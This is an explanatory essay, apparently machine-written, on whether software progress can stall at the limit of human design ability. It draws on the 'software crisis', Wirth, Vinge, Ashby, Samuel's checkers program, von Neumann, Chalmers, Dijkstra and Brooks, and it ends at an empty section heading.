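# Can software progress stall when human design ability is the limit?

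## What does the claim say, and what would count as a stall?

Some computer scientists have argued that software can keep growing while its technical quality stands still, because the people who design it have reached the limit of what people can design. Since the 1950s, software has spread from a few laboratories and payroll offices into telephones, cars, banks and power stations, and the largest programs now run to many millions of lines. This growth doesn't tell us whether the technical quality of software has also improved.

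The argument involves two quantities, scope and technical sophistication. Scope is how much software does and how widely people use it, including features, lines of code, users and tasks covered. A word processor that gains fifty menu commands has grown in scope. Technical sophistication is what software can do that earlier software could not do on the same hardware, or how much better it does the same tasks. It increases, for example, when a route planner finds the same shortest route in a hundredth of the steps. A stall occurs when progress in sophistication falls to about zero and stays there. If progress continues at a falling rate, it is a slowdown.

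Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Better software comes from human designers.
2. Designers cannot build systems beyond their own ability.
3. That ability is roughly fixed, since human minds do not improve from decade to decade as computer chips do.
4. Therefore sophistication stops rising, while scope, which needs only more programmers and more machines, continues to grow.

The argument usually leaves out a premise that its conclusion needs. A fixed ability implies a ceiling, but progress would stall today only if designers had already reached it, so anyone who puts a date on the stall needs to explain how close existing software is to the ceiling. The argument's second premise is also ambiguous, because "beyond their ability" can mean beyond what designers could do themselves or beyond what they can understand and control. Writers who fear a stall mostly have the second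 meaning in mind, and they write about complexity more often than intelligence.

### Earlier versions of the worry

In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty users, manufacturers and teachers of computing to Garmisch, in Germany. Naur and Randell (1969) edited the record of the meeting, *Software Engineering*, and the problems discussed there became known as the "software crisis". Participants complained that large systems came late, cost more than planned and fell short of their specifications. They often cited OS/360, an operating system (the program that manages a computer's other programs) on which IBM had spent at least 5,000 man-years. Its manager, Frederick Brooks, later drew on it for his argument about the limits of programming. Kolence disliked the word "crisis" but thought that large systems demanded more than designers' capabilities, theories and methods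 could supply. He said payroll and sorting programs gave no such trouble. Hastings, who worked among some fourteen large OS/360 installations, found their users reasonably satisfied. Historians have since played down the crisis. Haigh (2010), in *Crisis, What Crisis?*, found the phrase "software crisis" only in the editors' own text, credited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with spreading it in the 1970s, and argued that participants spoke of a crisis only in operating systems and programming languages. Hellige (2006) considers the conference's description of the crisis greatly exaggerated. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell judged packaged software very successful and saw the troubles of 1968 persisting in some large one-off systems. Fraser's remark at Garmisch is the most useful for the question of a stall, because it describes a gap that can widen indefinitely while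 software keeps improving. He said that the industry was making great progress but that demand was growing a good deal faster.

Wirth's law is a harsher complaint: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Wirth (1995), a Swiss designer of programming languages, published it in *A Plea for Lean Software* and credited it to his colleague Martin Reiser. Wirth recalled that around 1970 a text editor needed as little as 8,000 bytes of storage, while editors in 1995 used a hundred times as much to insert, delete and move text. He blamed vendors who adopt almost any feature users want, customers who cannot tell essential features from pleasant ones, and above all time pressure, since the first product on the market usually beats a better one that arrives second. His counterexample was Oberon, an operating system with its own programming language, which he and Jürg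 Gutknecht designed and built in three years. Its core, including the editor and compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. Wirth did think human understanding sets a kind of limit, because he believed nobody should build a system that no single person understands to a significant degree. But he concluded that bloated software was avoidable, so his law is a complaint about habits and incentives.

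Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Brandeis University who worked on robots and artificial life, came closer to the claim itself. In *Software Is a Cultural Solvent*, an April 2001 interview for the website Edge, Pollack (2001) put the biggest programs anyone can build at about ten million lines of code. He estimated that a creature, an ecosystem or a brain has the complexity of ten billion lines, a thousand times more. In *Software, Property & Human Civilization*, an Edge essay from that December, Pollack (2001) wrote that programmers had reached the limit about twenty years earlier and had been repackaging the same programs since. He considered Windows little more than its predecessor DOS "with wallpaper". Other writers have chosen different dates; Jonathan Edwards, a programming-language researcher, chose 1996.

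Ten million lines is a limit on size, and therefore on scope. Pollack also linked it to sophistication, since he thought artificial intelligence was failing because nobody could write a big enough program, however fast the computer. Both the number and the link are open to doubt. A text hosted by the computing laboratory Dynamicland (2015) discusses software of one hundred million lines, ten times Pollack's limit, which at 50 lines a page would fill 5,000 books of 400 pages each. The text describes that size as beyond human scale, then raises the possibility that the same software could be a thousand times smaller and also more powerful. It compares the pyramid of Giza, which is mostly solid brick with little usable space inside, to a structure of similar size built with arches from roughly a thousandth of the material. A program rebuilt in that way would be more sophisticated despite having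 fewer lines.

### Vinge's logarithm and the Age of Failed Dreams

The most explicit version of the claim came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had been known for the opposite forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called its creation the Singularity, but he also imagined futures without it. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set thousands of years after hardware and software have levelled off, and he described such futures directly in talks in 2005 and 2007.

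*Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", in which hardware improves exponentially for a while and then levels off. Vinge suggested that this could happen because hardware designers run out of inventiveness, or because software people find that they cannot manage complexity above a certain limit. One symptom he listed was a rule that he contrasted with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The rule is that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system increases in direct proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the underlying hardware, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory. He repeated the rule in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005).

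The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise ten to get that number: 1 for ten, 2 for a hundred, 3 for a thousand. Write H for the effectiveness of the hardware, as a multiple of some reference machine, E for the maximum effectiveness of the software, and k for a constant. Vinge's rule is then

E = k × log₁₀ H

Hardware ten times as effective as the reference machine allows software of effectiveness k. A hundredfold gain allows 2k, and a millionfold gain allows 6k. Each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same increment, though each is a far larger engineering achievement than the one before. By Wirth's figures, Intel's main family of processors became 335 times more powerful between 1978 and 1993. The base-10 logarithm of 335 is about 2.5, so those fifteen years of hardware progress would have raised software effectiveness by about 2.5k.

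If hardware improves exponentially, software under this rule keeps improving in a straight line, by about one increment every six years at Intel's pace. Each increment is a smaller proportion of what already exists. Going from ten to a hundred doubles E, while going from a hundred thousand to a million adds a fifth. The rule on its own therefore describes a slowdown, which becomes a stall only if hardware also stops improving.

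Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described a scenario in which software progress stalls because people never learn how to "do the software". Projects meant to exploit powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can disguise the failure. Large automation schemes end in disaster, such as a bug in a fully automatic air traffic system that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point at the same moment. Customers stop buying hardware that nobody can use, so manufacturers slow their improvements and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is near. Research in materials science then stagnates, partly for lack of new computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest, so the world ends up with excellent audio-visual entertainment, huge databases without the software to exploit them, and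 no strong artificial intelligence. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". The Long Now Foundation's summary of the same talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), gives failed billion-dollar projects at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control as real precedents.

In September 2005 and again in 2007, Vinge told his audience that he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He offered the stall as a scenario for planners, not a forecast, and gave symptoms to watch for. He had also warned the USENIX audience against accepting any single grand projection.

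Failed projects and bloated programs are weaker evidence that designers have hit a ceiling than they seem, because they would also appear if managers were careless, or if customers kept asking for larger systems while the craft improved at a healthy rate. The logarithmic rule is hard to test because effectiveness has no agreed unit. For example, say a program sorts a thousand records a second, and each tenfold gain in hardware lets its successor sort ten times as many. If effectiveness is the number of records sorted per second, it rises in step with the hardware and the rule is false, but if it is the number of digits in that figure, it goes from four to five to six and the rule is true. Without an agreed scale, almost any steady improvement can be described as logarithmic growth. The rule is also about maximum effectiveness, and the best program in existence shows only that the maximum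 is at least that high. Wirth had remarked that such laws in general can be neither proved nor refuted.

### Four readings

People who say that software has stopped advancing may mean any of four things, and the evidence that would support them differs.

| Reading | The claim | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | Human designers cannot get past a certain level of sophistication | Gains on the same hardware fall to about zero across many kinds of task and stay there, despite ample money, talent and effort |
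| Slowdown | Returns to design effort are diminishing | Gains continue, but each doubling takes more researchers or more years than the last |
| Mathematical limit | No program, whoever writes it, can do the task in fewer steps | A proof of the minimum number of steps, together with a known program that already meets it |
| Institutional stall | Designers could do better, but firms and users do not reward them for it | A group outside the usual pressures builds something clearly better, and the industry passes it over |

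Vinge suggested that software people may be unable to manage complexity above some limit, which would be a hard ceiling. His logarithmic rule describes a slowdown. Wirth's complaint is institutional. Pollack argued both that there is a limit on size and that the DOS file system and the QWERTY keyboard will never disappear, however poor they are, because too many other things depend on them. He also doubted that the first premise must hold forever, and was trying to make software that grows more complex without a designer.

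None of these writers relied on the mathematical limit, but it is the only reading that a proof can settle. A program must check every name in an unsorted list of a million to be certain that a particular name is missing. A program that already does only that has no steps left to save, however able its designers are. These limits apply to individual tasks, so reaching them on a few tasks is poor evidence about software as a whole.

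The hard ceiling and the institutional stall are the most difficult pair to separate, because both produce a flat record. A counterexample would distinguish them, and Oberon is a candidate. Two people built a system that did much of what commercial systems did with a fraction of the memory, so the commercial systems cannot have been the best that human designers could manage. This evidence is limited because Wirth, one of the two, was judging his own work, and he kept graphics and icons out of the basic system. Oberon is good evidence that existing functions could be leaner, but much weaker evidence that designers could have produced new capabilities. Telling a ceiling from a slowdown mostly requires waiting, because a flat decade may be a pause. A steady rate of gain may also hide a steep rise in the number of people needed to sustain it.

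### Why the hardware has to stay the same

Users experience hardware and software together, so a change in one can hide a change in the other. In a hypothetical case, a task takes 100 seconds in 1978, and in 1993 a newer program on a newer computer does it in one second. The task runs a hundred times faster, but if the newer computer is 335 times faster, the old program would have finished on it in about 0.3 seconds, so the software has become more than three times slower. If the newer program had taken a hundredth of a second instead, software would have contributed a thirtyfold speedup on top of the hardware's.

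A fixed-hardware comparison solves this problem by running the old and new programs on the same machine and the same task, so that any difference is due to the software. Wirth's law implicitly predicts that the new program will perform worse. Vinge's rule also yields a prediction, which needs no unit of effectiveness. If a program's maximum effectiveness depends only on the hardware, then that maximum is fixed for a given machine. Programs might improve for some years as programmers approach it, but the gains would eventually have to stop. Long-continued improvement on an unchanged machine would therefore count against both the rule and a hard ceiling.

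The choice of machine can bias the comparison, because a new program may need more memory than an old machine has, and on a new machine it may benefit from features that did not exist when the old program was written. Ideally one tests both programs on both machines. If the old program could not do the task at all, there is no ratio to calculate, even though a wholly new ability is the clearest case of greater sophistication. In those cases, the test is whether the new program would have run in a tolerable time on the hardware its predecessors had.

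## Can a designer build a program that does better than the designer?

The argument for a stall assumes that designers cannot build systems that exceed their own ability. Ordinary tools seem to refute this if it means that a system cannot outperform its designers. A pocket calculator, for example, divides long numbers faster than any of the engineers who designed it. But the engineers knew how to divide, and the calculator only carries out their method quickly. A defender of the premise can therefore make a narrower claim, that a program may be faster and more accurate than its author but cannot contain better ideas about the task than the author put in.

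Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described the narrower version as a popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He rejected it, mainly on the evidence of a program that played checkers (draughts). Games test the premise well because the designer can play against the program, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

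### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who built machines to study how brains adapt, had answered the same objection in 1952 in a paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* His argument has four steps:

1. A designer who specifies a machine's play in full detail can draw only on his own ideas about good chess, so those ideas limit the machine.
2. A source of random variation can supply moves that the designer would never have proposed, including some that he would have rejected as bad.
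3. The machine plays many games, keeps the ways of playing that lead to wins and drops those that lead to losses.
4. Wins and losses depend on the rules of chess and on the opponent, whatever the designer believes. The machine can therefore end up with better play than the designer could have specified.

The editorial introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's papers, *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, restates the conclusion by describing the true designer of such a machine as its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

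When Ashby presented the argument, two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected to its use of chance. They argued that a random source adds no information and that a systematic search would do as well. A small example suggests they were right. Suppose there are a thousand ways to play an opening, and ten of them would beat the designer. A machine that picks at random will need about 100 tries on average to find one of the ten. A machine that works through a list will need about 91 if the ten are scattered evenly through it, because it never tries the same one twice. Neither machine can identify the ten until it has played the games.

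The argument therefore depends on the third step. The variation can come from a random source, a list or any other source that the designer hasn't filtered, provided that variations are kept or discarded according to the results of play. The first step is too strong, because a designer can specify every instruction in a search procedure and still not know which move it will choose in a given position. Even a machine without any feedback may therefore find moves that its designer would have missed.

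### Intelligence as selection

Ashby returned to the subject with a more general theory in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He accepted that human ability is fixed. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and nobody above 200, so he saw no point in waiting for a genius to solve the hardest social and economic problems. Similarly, the Romans could not have solved their engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves. Their successors used engines, and a workman in the 1950s could control a thousand horsepower while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. Ashby wanted a device that would amplify intelligence in the same way, taking in a little and putting out a lot.

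For this Ashby needed a definition of intelligence that an engineer could use, and he chose appropriate selection, which means picking the right item from a set of possibilities. He thought producing possibilities was trivial. A child doodling at random could write the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. With about 50 signs to choose from at each place, there are roughly 2⁷³ such strings. Ashby calculated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, read in a suitable code, produce the right one over a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he will write false equations just as readily. Learning mathematics makes him produce fewer but better strings.

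Selection can also be measured in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and choosing one of n equally likely items takes log₂ n bits. Ashby imagined needing a plumber and knowing only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, so his one-bit decision leads to a selection more than fifteen times as large. He argued that designers can likewise select a mechanism that then does the main selecting. He compared this to a stoker who keeps a whole factory running by shoveling coal into a furnace. The stoker's work and the burning of the coal each obey the conservation of energy, but the burning coal releases energy that the stoker did not supply.

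Ashby had built a small working example, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and the boxes' electrical settings affected one another. If the needles did not settle at the centre, the machine switched to other combinations of settings until the needles were stable. The settings came from a table of random numbers that offered about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out in advance which would succeed. Because a printed table of random numbers is a fixed list, the Homeostat also supports the objection that the variation need not be random at the time.

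The theory has two limits. The first, which Ashby discussed at length, is the time a search takes. If a solution has a thousand components with a hundred possible values each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and no machine could test them all. If each component can be tested separately, there are only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, which at one a second take a little over a day. Ashby expected that many practical problems could be divided this way, at least partly, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. The second limit is the test itself. In his scheme the designer builds a part that comes to rest only when certain stated conditions hold, such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed. The designer need not know how to reach the goal, but has to state it so exactly that a machine can check it. That is easy for winning a game of chess, but not for making a good word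 processor or a fair tax system.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, tested these ideas on an IBM 704 computer and published his results in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959 as *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He chose checkers because its rules are simple but nobody could play it by brute calculation. He estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

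The program used look-ahead search. From the current position it generated every legal move, every reply, and every answer to each reply, usually to a depth of at least three moves, counting both sides. It looked further ahead where pieces were about to be captured, since a score taken halfway through an exchange is misleading, but never beyond twenty moves. It then scored the final positions and worked backwards using minimax, which assumes that the opponent picks the move with the lowest score for the machine and the machine picks the one with the highest. Samuel usually allowed 30 seconds a move. Scoring one position with 16 features took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could score at most about 4,000 positions before it moved.

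The score came from an evaluation function, the part of a game program that rates a position without searching further. Samuel's was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is the difference between the two sides in one feature of the position, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many of its men hold the centre. Each w is a weight, positive or negative, for how much that feature matters. The program added a separate term for the number of pieces, counting a king as one and a half ordinary men.

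Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored the positions it met in play, each with the score its search had given it. If a later search of depth three ended at a stored position, the program could use the stored score, which also came from a search of depth three, so it effectively looked six moves ahead. It then stored the starting position of this search with its six-move score, so the depth could keep growing in later games. After storing about 53,000 positions, the program opened very well and recognised most won and lost endings far in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel called it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it needed at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

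In learning by generalisation, the program adjusted the weights instead of storing positions. Samuel set up two copies, Alpha and Beta, to play each other. Alpha changed its weights after its moves, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a set of weights that no small change could improve. Alpha also replaced features that seemed useless with the next ones on a reserve list.

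No expert was available to judge whether Alpha's weights were good, so Samuel had the program compare two scores. Alpha recorded the score of a position. After each side had made one move, it ran a full search from the new position. The search looked further into the game, so its result was likely to be more accurate. If the result was higher than the earlier score, the earlier score had been too low, and the features that had pulled it down deserved less weight.

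For each feature the program kept a correlation C between −1 and 1, a running record of how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as the error. After each usable comparison it changed C as follows:

new C = old C + (s − old C) / N

Here s is +1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ. N is roughly the number of times the program has used the feature, but never less than 16, so that one surprise cannot change C much. Samuel's program made each weight a power of two, with an exponent proportional to C. The feature with the highest correlation received the maximum weight, up to 2¹⁸.

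With a maximum of 16, or 2⁴, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose there are only two features, with the values shown below. The position scores 16 − 4 = 12, and the later search returns 24, so the error is +12. (Samuel had the program ignore errors smaller than the average weight, which here is 10.)

| | Centre control | Mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the feature | +1 | −1 |
| Old correlation | 0.40 | 0.20 |
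| Old weight | 16 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | +16 | −4 |
| Sign agrees with the error? | Yes | No |
| New correlation, with N = 16 | 0.40 + 0.60/16 = 0.4375 | 0.20 − 1.20/16 = 0.125 |
| New weight | 16 | 2 |

Centre control still has the highest correlation, so it keeps the maximum weight. Mobility previously had half the correlation of centre control, so it had half the power, which gave a weight of 2², or 4. Its correlation is now about 0.29 of centre control's, which gives a power of about 1.1, rounded to 1, and a weight of 2. The same position would now score 16 − 2 = 14, a little closer to the 24 that the search found.

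Hundreds of such corrections produced a competent player. In one series of 42 games, the program made 1,039 sets of adjustments. The first 13 or 14 games showed that many of its features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been treating advantages as drawbacks or the reverse. Samuel reported that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote the program.

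Samuel's program is a counterexample to the narrower version of the premise. Samuel did not know the right weights, and often did not know whether a feature was good or bad. Using information it got from the game through search, the program found values that worked better than his own judgement. This also supports Bigelow and Wiesner, because Alpha's variations were largely systematic. It took its new features from a list and calculated its new weights from its errors.

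### What Samuel supplied, and how well the program played

Samuel still wrote the search, the learning procedure and a list of 38 features by hand, of which the program used 16 at a time. He also did not let the program change the scoring term for the number of pieces. If he had reversed that term's sign, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away. The learning procedure only required the program's earlier scores to match its later ones. Without the fixed term, the program could have met that requirement without learning to play better, by counting the squares on the board, which never change.

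The list of features was the most serious restriction. Samuel would have preferred the program to invent its own, but he wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do that. He also could not program some ideas that expert players seemed to use, because he had been unable to define them, so his limits did restrict the program. The restriction was looser than it sounds, since he had found some of the features more or less by accident, and others were mechanical combinations of simpler ones. After 42 games, the feature with the largest weight was one of these combinations, which joined mobility with control of the centre. But the program could not learn, however much it played, an idea that was neither on the list nor a combination of items on it.

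The results were also uneven. Amateurs who played the program during its first series of games called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end of that series it had become a better-than-average player. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a corner of the board. Wiener attributed its weakness in endings to the programmers' choice to use the same strategy at every stage of the game.

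The program soon gained a better reputation than its play justified. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, whom IBM's *Research News* described as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a correction by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook later became far stronger than Samuel's. Nealey was not yet a state champion. He won that title in 1966, in an event that no recognised master had ever won, and he had apparently made his name by beating local players. Chinook's analysis shows that the 1962 game was even until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he removed the last man guarding his back row and gave the program a free king. Nine moves later the program made a serious mistake, which Samuel praised in his notes as a masterstroke, but Nealey missed the draw it allowed.

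Nealey won a rematch by post the following year, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were competing for the world championship, and lost all eight. Schaeffer adds that the 1962 game persuaded many people that computers had solved checkers, and that researchers largely ignored the game for the next 25 years.

Samuel's program is still a counterexample despite these defeats, because the premise compares a program with its own designer, and Samuel was evidently not a master. The defeats are consistent with a weaker claim, that programs can outperform their designers but not the best humans. Trained game programs later refuted that claim.

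### Von Neumann's threshold

The premise may rest on a more general intuition that a maker must be at least as complicated as what it makes. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design the first modern computers, examined this intuition in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). By "complication" he meant a machine's capacity to do difficult and involved things, and he admitted that the concept was vague.

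Von Neumann noted that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and that a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and instructions for building it. This suggests that complication falls with each generation of machines. But he also noted that today's organisms descend from much simpler ones, which suggests the reverse. He concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while larger ones can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that this size is in the millions of parts, if the parts are of a dozen or two simple kinds, but said he had no good estimate.

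To show that a machine need not build something simpler than itself, he described one with three components: A builds any machine from its description, B copies descriptions, and C controls A and B. Given a description of A + B + C, C has B copy the description, has A build a new A + B + C from one copy, and attaches another copy to the new machine. The new machine is a complete duplicate that can repeat the process. If the description also includes another device, D, each new machine contains D as well. A random change in the part of the description that covers D produces a modified device, D′, which all later generations inherit. Most random changes elsewhere leave the machine or its offspring unable to reproduce.

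The argument refutes the general intuition, since a machine can make something at least as complicated as itself without contradiction, but it is much less informative about human designers. The constructor works only from a complete description, which von Neumann considered as complicated as the machine it describes. He did not explain how a human or a machine writes a better description than the previous one. In his scheme, improvements would have to come from random changes, with the successful variants surviving, as in biology. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, therefore interprets the threshold as the minimum that machines need for open-ended evolution. Rocha also notes that von Neumann thought self-copying alone was trivial, because crystals can do it.

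If people count as machines in von Neumann's sense, they are presumably above the threshold, so the threshold doesn't limit what they can build. It also gives no reason to expect them to build anything better next year. Von Neumann left open whether machines could evolve from less efficient to more efficient types, because nobody had defined efficiency for them. Vinge's logarithmic rule has the same gap.

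### Methods that can be extended

A designer who has built something better than before may not be able to do it again. The difference between improving once and improving repeatedly is central to the philosopher David Chalmers's analysis of machines that design machines. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) begins with an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

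Chalmers divided the argument into stages. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people produce AI. A method is extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, but Chalmers observed that it is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not make the children cleverer. Parents produce a mind without knowing how it works, so they have nothing to adjust. Someone who copied a human brain neuron by neuron, without understanding it, might have the same problem.

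*Extensibility argument for greater than human intelligence*, on the online forum LessWrong, suggests programming as a possible extendible method because all known software seems improvable. As a reply to the claim that software has stalled, this nearly assumes its conclusion. People who believe that software has stopped advancing deny that it is still improvable in the relevant way, and only the record of actual improvements can settle whether they are right.

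For a while, Samuel could extend his method by changing the learning procedure and running it again, which is easier than improving play move by move. But by 1959 he thought his tests had reached diminishing returns, and he proposed working next on getting the program to generate its own features. A method can therefore be extendible in some respects but not others, and the obstacle may be a part that still depends on what the designer can put into words.

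For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Say a designer with an intelligence of 1 on some hypothetical scale can build a system of 1.1. If each system can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the eighth in the series reaches 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, and growth continues without limit. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, every system is still better than its designer, but the series never gets past about 1.21.

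The thesis therefore claims much more than that the second premise is false. Samuel's result shows that a designer's product can exceed the designer at something, but it does not show how large later gains will be. The thesis is also hard to test, because it requires a scale for measuring both intelligence and design ability, and Chalmers acknowledged that one might question whether intelligence is a single measurable property. One reason to doubt the thesis is that each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, so that a designer who is 10 per cent better finds less than 10 per cent more improvement.

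### Playing better and designing better

Good argues that a machine that surpasses people at intellectual work would also surpass them at design. This follows from his definition, which includes design among the things the machine does better than people. Samuel's program could not design. It chose moves and adjusted 16 weights by a rule that Samuel had written, but it could not change the rule.

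After the first series of 28 games, Alpha had won 16 and lost 12, and its weights had swung about erratically. Samuel studied the record and found several faults. Opponents' bad moves often led the program to overrate its own earlier position, so he made it learn less from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. New features were dominating the evaluation before there was enough evidence for them, so he had the program introduce one every 32 moves instead of every eight. The program also credited positions that permitted a spectacular move instead of the quieter moves that had prepared it, so he let it compare positions further apart. Finally, he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied its weights, because a single win might have been luck.

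In the first 28 games of the next series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel cautioned that the two sets of figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha some of the time. Even so, the weights were now much more stable. Samuel played checkers worse than his program, but he worked out why it was learning badly. For Good's argument to apply, the program would have had to find and correct those four faults without him.

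## How does the limit of human understanding affect large programs?

Samuel could correct his checkers program because it was small enough for one person to study in full. No one could study all of IBM's OS/360, which took more than a hundred working lifetimes to build. Some writers fear that software progress could stall because designers cannot understand programs this large well enough to improve them.

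### A fixed mind and a faster machine

The best-known statement of the problem is Dijkstra's 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*. Dijkstra observed that programming had become harder as computers improved, though many had expected it to become easy once machines were faster and had more memory. Computers became more than a thousand times as powerful, and people's ambitions for them grew in proportion, but programmers had to meet those ambitions with the same brains as before. He considered brainpower the scarcest resource in computing, and said that a competent programmer is aware of "the strictly limited size of his own skull".

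Large programs strain human understanding because nobody can check them case by case. A program with 30 independent on-off settings has 2³⁰ possible combinations, about a billion. A computer running a thousand tests a second would take 12 days to try them all, but with 60 settings it would take more than 36 million years. Dijkstra pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but is hopeless for showing that none remain. Programmers therefore have to understand the program well enough to reason about it.

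Much depends on how quickly this work grows with the length of the program. Some people had suggested that effort rises with the square of length. A program 100 times as long would then take 10,000 times the effort, and any fixed group of programmers would soon reach a practical ceiling. Dijkstra replied that nobody had proved such a law. He believed that abstraction, using a component through a simple description without knowing how it works inside, could keep effort proportional to length, so the longer program would take only 100 times the effort. He had looked for a fundamental reason why abstraction should fail and found none, though he admitted that this left him with an assumption. He also thought that people can solve a problem satisfactorily only if it divides cleanly into parts.

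Dijkstra's 1972 forecast now looks far too optimistic. He thought that before the end of the 1970s programmers might need only a few per cent of the labour to build the systems that were then straining their ability, and that the results might be almost free of bugs. Fourteen years later, Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, still described software projects as prone to missed schedules, blown budgets and flawed products. But Dijkstra had also warned that better tools would not make programming easy, because they would free programmers to attempt problems that had been beyond them. If he was right, programmers will always work near the limit of their ability, and their difficulties are poor evidence that software has stopped advancing.

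The lecture also gives a reason to doubt that design ability is fixed. Backus-Naur Form is a notation for writing down the grammar of a programming language, and the 1960 report on the language ALGOL used it very effectively. Programmers took years to move from this notation to compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) that follow the grammar directly. Dijkstra thought they could have taken that step in minutes if they had known the patterns of abstraction that he and his colleagues had since identified. Programmers had gained this knowledge without any change in their brains. Old habits can also limit design ability. When Dijkstra gave a small problem to experienced programmers, none of them found the simplest solution, because they could think of repetition only as a loop with a counter.

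### Brooks's arithmetic

Brooks, who had managed OS/360, argued in 1986 that no single invention then in view would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He divided the difficulty of building software into essential complexity, which lies in the problem itself, and accidental complexity, which comes from tools and methods. A payroll program has to apply the tax rules whatever language it is written in, so the complexity of those rules is essential. Keeping track of which memory cell holds the tax rate is accidental, and a high-level language does that for the programmer.

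Suppose that accidental work takes up a share a of the total effort and that a new tool removes all of it. The remaining effort is 1 − a, so productivity rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − a)

Removing half of the effort doubles productivity, and removing three quarters quadruples it. A tenfold gain requires removing nine tenths. Brooks doubted that accidental work still took up that much of programmers' time. He wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which means that the languages had removed at least 80 per cent of the earlier effort. With a fivefold gain, a job that once took 100 hours would take 20, and a further tenfold gain would be possible only if at least 18 of those 20 hours were accidental work.

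The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on Brooks's belief that conceptual work took most of the time, and he did not measure its share. The formula also assumes that the amount of conceptual work stays the same whatever the tool does.

Fred Brooks gave four reasons why the essential difficulty of software is hard to reduce. Programmers merge similar parts into one, so a larger program contains more different parts, whereas a larger building may repeat the same floor. Software also has to conform to laws, institutions and other programs whose rules differ for no good reason, and redesigning the software alone cannot remove that complexity. Successful programs have to keep changing because users find new uses for them and because they outlive the machines they first ran on. Finally, software has no natural shape in space, so programmers have no equivalent of a floor plan that would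 make contradictions obvious.

Brooks expected steady work on many modest innovations to produce the tenfold gain that no single one could, and he did not conclude that software had stalled. He thought hardware's rapid progress was the anomaly, since no other technology had improved its price-performance a millionfold in 30 years. He also suggested buying software instead of building it. If ten firms buy one payroll package instead of each writing its own, the package's developers are in effect ten times as productive without working any faster. This mostly brings existing software to more users, so it increases scope more than sophistication.

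Brooks also suggested finding and training great designers. He wrote that the best designers produce faster, smaller and simpler structures with less effort, and that the gap between great and average designers approaches a factor of ten. He referred to "study after study" without naming any. If he was even roughly right, most existing software is well below any limit on what human designers can achieve.

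### Why large systems become harder to change

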